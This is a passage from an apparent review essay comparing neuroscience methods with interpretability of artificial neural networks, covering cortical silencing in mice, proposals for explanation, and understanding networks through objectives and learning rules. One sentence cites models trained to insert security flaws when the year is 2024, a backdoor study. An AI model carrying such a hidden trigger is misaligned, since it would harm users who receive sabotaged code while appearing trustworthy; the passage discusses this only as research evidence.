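Their best example concerns how parts depend on one another. Mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the wait, neural activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicted which movement was coming. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side in 2016, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently, either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other.

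These proposals guard against different mistakes, so a researcher could follow all of them. Vilas et al. and He et al. mainly want to stop people from explaining a behaviour they have not defined, while Hu et al. want to stop them from concluding too much from one experiment. But the evidence for the proposals is mostly examples chosen with hindsight. A better test would be to give several teams the same network, ask some to follow one of the proposals, and see whose explanations best predict the effects of new interventions.

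### Understanding a network through its training

All of these proposals assume that researchers should look for a readable account of what a network's parts do. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who had also worked on the microprocessor study, questioned this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They pointed out that a programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, which may have no short description. People may therefore understand it best through its objective, architecture, learning rule and training data.

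They suggest that the same may be true of brains, and simple arithmetic supports this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and recording even one bit about each would take over 16,000 times as much. The genome can't list the connections one by one, so it must contain rules for growing and changing them, and these rules could be much simpler than the brain that results.

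This explains well why a network has its abilities, but it is less useful for finding out how a particular network works. The Clock and the Pizza came from the same task and learning rule and almost the same architecture, so someone who knew only how the networks had learned could easily have given the wrong explanation of one of them. The models trained to insert security flaws when the year was 2024 also show that much can depend on a small part of the data.

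Neuroscientists also can't look up the brain's objective or its learning rule. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight in most artificial networks. To find out, neuroscientists will have to record from synapses and intervene on them as animals learn. They will use the same methods they now use to study circuits, with the same risks of error.
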